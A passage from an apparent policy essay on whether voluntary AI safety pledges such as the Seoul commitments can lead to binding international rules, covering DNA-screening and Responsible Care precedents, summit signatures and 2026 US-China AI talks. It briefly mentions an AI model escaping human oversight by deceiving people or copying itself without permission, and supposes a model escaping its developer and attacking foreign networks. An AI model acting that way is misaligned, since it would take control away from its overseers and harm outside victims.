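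Government interest came first here as well, since a federal advisory board had recommended screening standards in 2006. The companies were screening before the government told them how, and officials could build on what they did. Companies and officials then developed their rules at the same time, so it is hard to say who was following whom.

Progress after that was slow. The American guidance stayed voluntary. In April 2024 the White House announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screened, but a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace those rules. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. By 2025, sixteen years after the industry's first rules, no international treaty required screening.

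The screening was also weaker than its supporters had hoped. In an experiment described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. A company that screens carefully also pays for staff that a careless competitor doesn't need, and some companies that screen have asked governments to make the rules compulsory.

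This case had nearly everything the four routes require, including shared definitions, a measure companies could afford, firms that wanted their rivals to be bound too, and a text ready for officials to use. It still produced no treaty. It lacked an event like the discovery of the ozone hole, or a government prepared to penalize those who stayed out.

### Responsible Care and pledges without sanctions

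A pledge also has to change what companies do, or it will mislead the governments that hope to build on it. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that Canadian chemical companies started in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required every member to join. The programme did not require outside checks in its early years.

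Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in their 2000 paper *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic releases that American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

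Companies that polluted more may have had more reason to join, and may have found it harder to improve. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in a 2013 study of plants from 1988 to 2001, and still found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, which membership cut by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on other people. If that explains the difference, it is discouraging for the Seoul commitments. Developers have their own reasons to stop a chatbot from embarrassing them, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be people outside the company.

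The trade association later made independent certification compulsory. The Seoul commitments are still at the earlier stage, without outside checks or penalties.

### What governments signed at the AI summits

China, the United States and Britain have signed the same summit text twice, and each time it contained no limits.

| Summit | Text | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
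| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Not a signatory | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | Not a signatory | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

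In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe Bletchley as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. They add that Britain has limited leverage to go further because it lacks America's influence over the industry and China's economic weight. Britain could get companies from rival countries to sign the same pledge, but it had little to offer their governments in return for a binding rule.

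Freshfields noted that most of the government texts at Seoul came from a group of Western-allied democracies. The company pledge drew signatories from outside that group, and Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had joined.

The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed a broad statement that covered access to AI, energy use and jobs as well as safety. The United States did not sign, and Vice-President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation. Britain also declined, saying the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. All three countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which kept to general language about trustworthy AI.

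Governments moved further apart at the other meetings of 2026. The G7, which includes the United States and Britain but not China, met at Évian in June and concentrated on child safety, supply chains and infrastructure. All 193 members of the United Nations had seats at a new dialogue on AI in Geneva in July, but the United States took part only at working level, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States had meanwhile been gathering partners for Pax Silica, its own initiative on chips, AI and rare earths.

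Tanner and colleagues also report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions collected by the organisers before the Geneva meeting, governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference matters for any treaty, and it means that companies signing a safety pledge are addressing a subject that many governments don't consider the most urgent.

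### The plan for shared thresholds

Part of the Seoul summit was meant to connect the company pledge with government policy. In the Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, which was also the deadline for the companies' frameworks.

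The ministers had already named the AI abilities that worried them. One was giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model's ability to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These descriptions were specific enough that testers could have turned them into measurements.

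Governments did not agree on shared thresholds at the Paris summit, and the summit's statement did not mention the plan to set them. Other promises from Seoul made more progress. Scientists delivered the full international report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and government safety institutes formed a network. Those projects needed research and meetings, while an agreed threshold would have put pressure on governments to act when a model crossed it.

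Companies and governments also had an excuse to wait for each other. Under Commitment II, companies were to follow any thresholds their home governments agreed on, while the ministers planned to develop those thresholds with the companies. Twelve companies eventually published their own frameworks, but the governments never set a common standard.

Even if the plan had succeeded, it might not have applied to Zhipu. China had not joined the Ministerial Statement, so Zhipu's home government would not have been a party to any thresholds agreed under it. The three Chinese companies are the only signatories whose government joined neither Seoul text.

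### Official US–China talks in December 2026

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the computing power that frontier AI requires. The United States has roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, one week before the Seoul summit. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

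Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of US-China talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Asia Times (2026), many Chinese commentators distrusted Washington's motives. They thought it wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, and they expected more restrictions to follow.

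The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both results and said the next round would be in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

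The channel is more like the Cold War hotline than the Seoul commitments, and it is useful even without any limits on AI. If a model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation from Washington could keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

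Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious aim on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Commitment I also covers this subject, and company frameworks would be useful in such an exchange. American officials could bring nine frameworks from US signatories. Chinese officials could bring Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and the state's guidance, but no framework is known from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

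Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human. This agreement goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how it would work.

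Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the restrictions and said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported account of the meeting did not mention the exchange of testing practices. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

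In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but welcomed further dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's opposition to global regulation leaves little room for UN-led rules, so US-China talks are for now more likely to produce a limit.

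Officials have not credited the Seoul commitments in any account of the talks. If the pledge had helped, the two sides might be expected to name a shared test or adopt a cyber or biological threshold from a published framework. Even a joint list of dangerous capabilities would be some evidence that it had helped.

### Whether Chinese companies can move ahead of Beijing

A sceptic could argue that company pledges can't come before agreements between governments in China. A Chinese developer needs official permission to offer its models to the public and depends on the state's goodwill in many other ways. On this view, it can't commit to anything that Beijing hasn't already approved, so its pledge only repeats government policy or will lapse when policy changes.

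Zhipu's signature is evidence that company pledges can come before agreements between governments. Zhipu signed the commitments at Seoul even though the Chinese government joined neither of the official texts, and seven months before China had a comparable domestic pledge. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The Chinese government evidently doesn't require companies to wait until it has signed an agreement itself.

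But a lack of endorsement is not the same as opposition. The Seoul Declaration came from a small group of American allies and partners, so China's absence from it is weak evidence of opposition. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is stronger evidence, because a larger group backed that statement, including Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Even so, China had signed at Bletchley six months earlier and had discussed AI with American officials the week before. Zhipu could reasonably have judged that a voluntary safety pledge would cause it no trouble, or it may have asked the government first, but there is no public evidence to show which.

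The signature therefore shows that a Chinese company can act where its government has no firm position, but not that it could defy Beijing, for example by sharing unreleased models with American testers or refusing to supply the army. The reply is weaker still because the three companies have not yet published their frameworks, the step that would have put them ahead of Chinese policy in practice.

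Zhipu's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights is better evidence, because no published Chinese rule is known to have required it. If regulators now wrote a similar waiting period into a standard, a Chinese company would have acted before its government. It is plausible that they will, because Chinese regulators have built on industry pledges before. But regulators may also have asked for the delay in private, in which case Zhipu was following their request.

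American companies face a milder version of the same problem. They can publish what they like, but they can't negotiate export controls or promise that their government will accept inspections. A company pledge in either country can prepare the technical part of an agreement but not the political part.

### Whether pledges delay regulation

Pledges may make binding rules less likely. In a 2000 paper, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett analysed companies that voluntarily do just enough to make a law seem not worth pursuing. They found that this can benefit society as well as the companies, because lawmaking is costly.

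Suppose a safety law would bring benefits worth 5, but the work and conflict of passing it would offset 3 of that. Without a pledge, lawmakers pass the law and society gains 2. If companies promise measures worth 2.5, the law would add only another 2.5, which is less than the 3 lost in passing it. Lawmakers therefore don't pass it, and society gains 2.5 instead of 2.

That depends on companies keeping the promise. A pledge does the most harm when it is weak and outsiders can't tell. If the companies' measures are worth only 1 but lawmakers still believe they are worth 2.5, lawmakers pass no law and society gains 1 instead of 2. If they had known the true value, they would have passed the law, because it would have added 4 at a cost of 3.

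Britain is a possible example of a company pledge delaying regulation. The government elected in July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit, promised to regulate the most advanced AI but had not done so a year later, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The Seoul pledge did not stop ministers from promising a law, though it may have made it easier to delay one. Ministers also wanted economic growth from AI, and there is no direct evidence that the pledge caused the delay.

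In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. By then, the government's testing centre had voluntary agreements with five leading American developers. An official who prefers light regulation can cite such agreements as proof that a law is unnecessary, although Trump's general opposition to new guardrails is probably the stronger reason for the voluntary approach.

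In California, however, the pledge probably made SB 53 easier to pass. Most of the American signatories had already published safety frameworks by the time the law required them, so it was hard for these companies to argue that the requirement was unworkable. The pledge may also have limited the law to what companies had already accepted.

Governments can also delay laws for reasons other than company pledges. In 2026, the European Union, which has the most extensive AI legislation, postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

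Company pledges are less likely to delay agreements between governments, because no binding limit on frontier models was close to agreement when the companies signed. The greater risk is that officials overestimate what the pledges already provide. An American negotiator who assumed that Zhipu and MiniMax were applying Seoul thresholds might see less need to ask the Chinese government for any, even though neither company is known to have published the safety framework that would set them.
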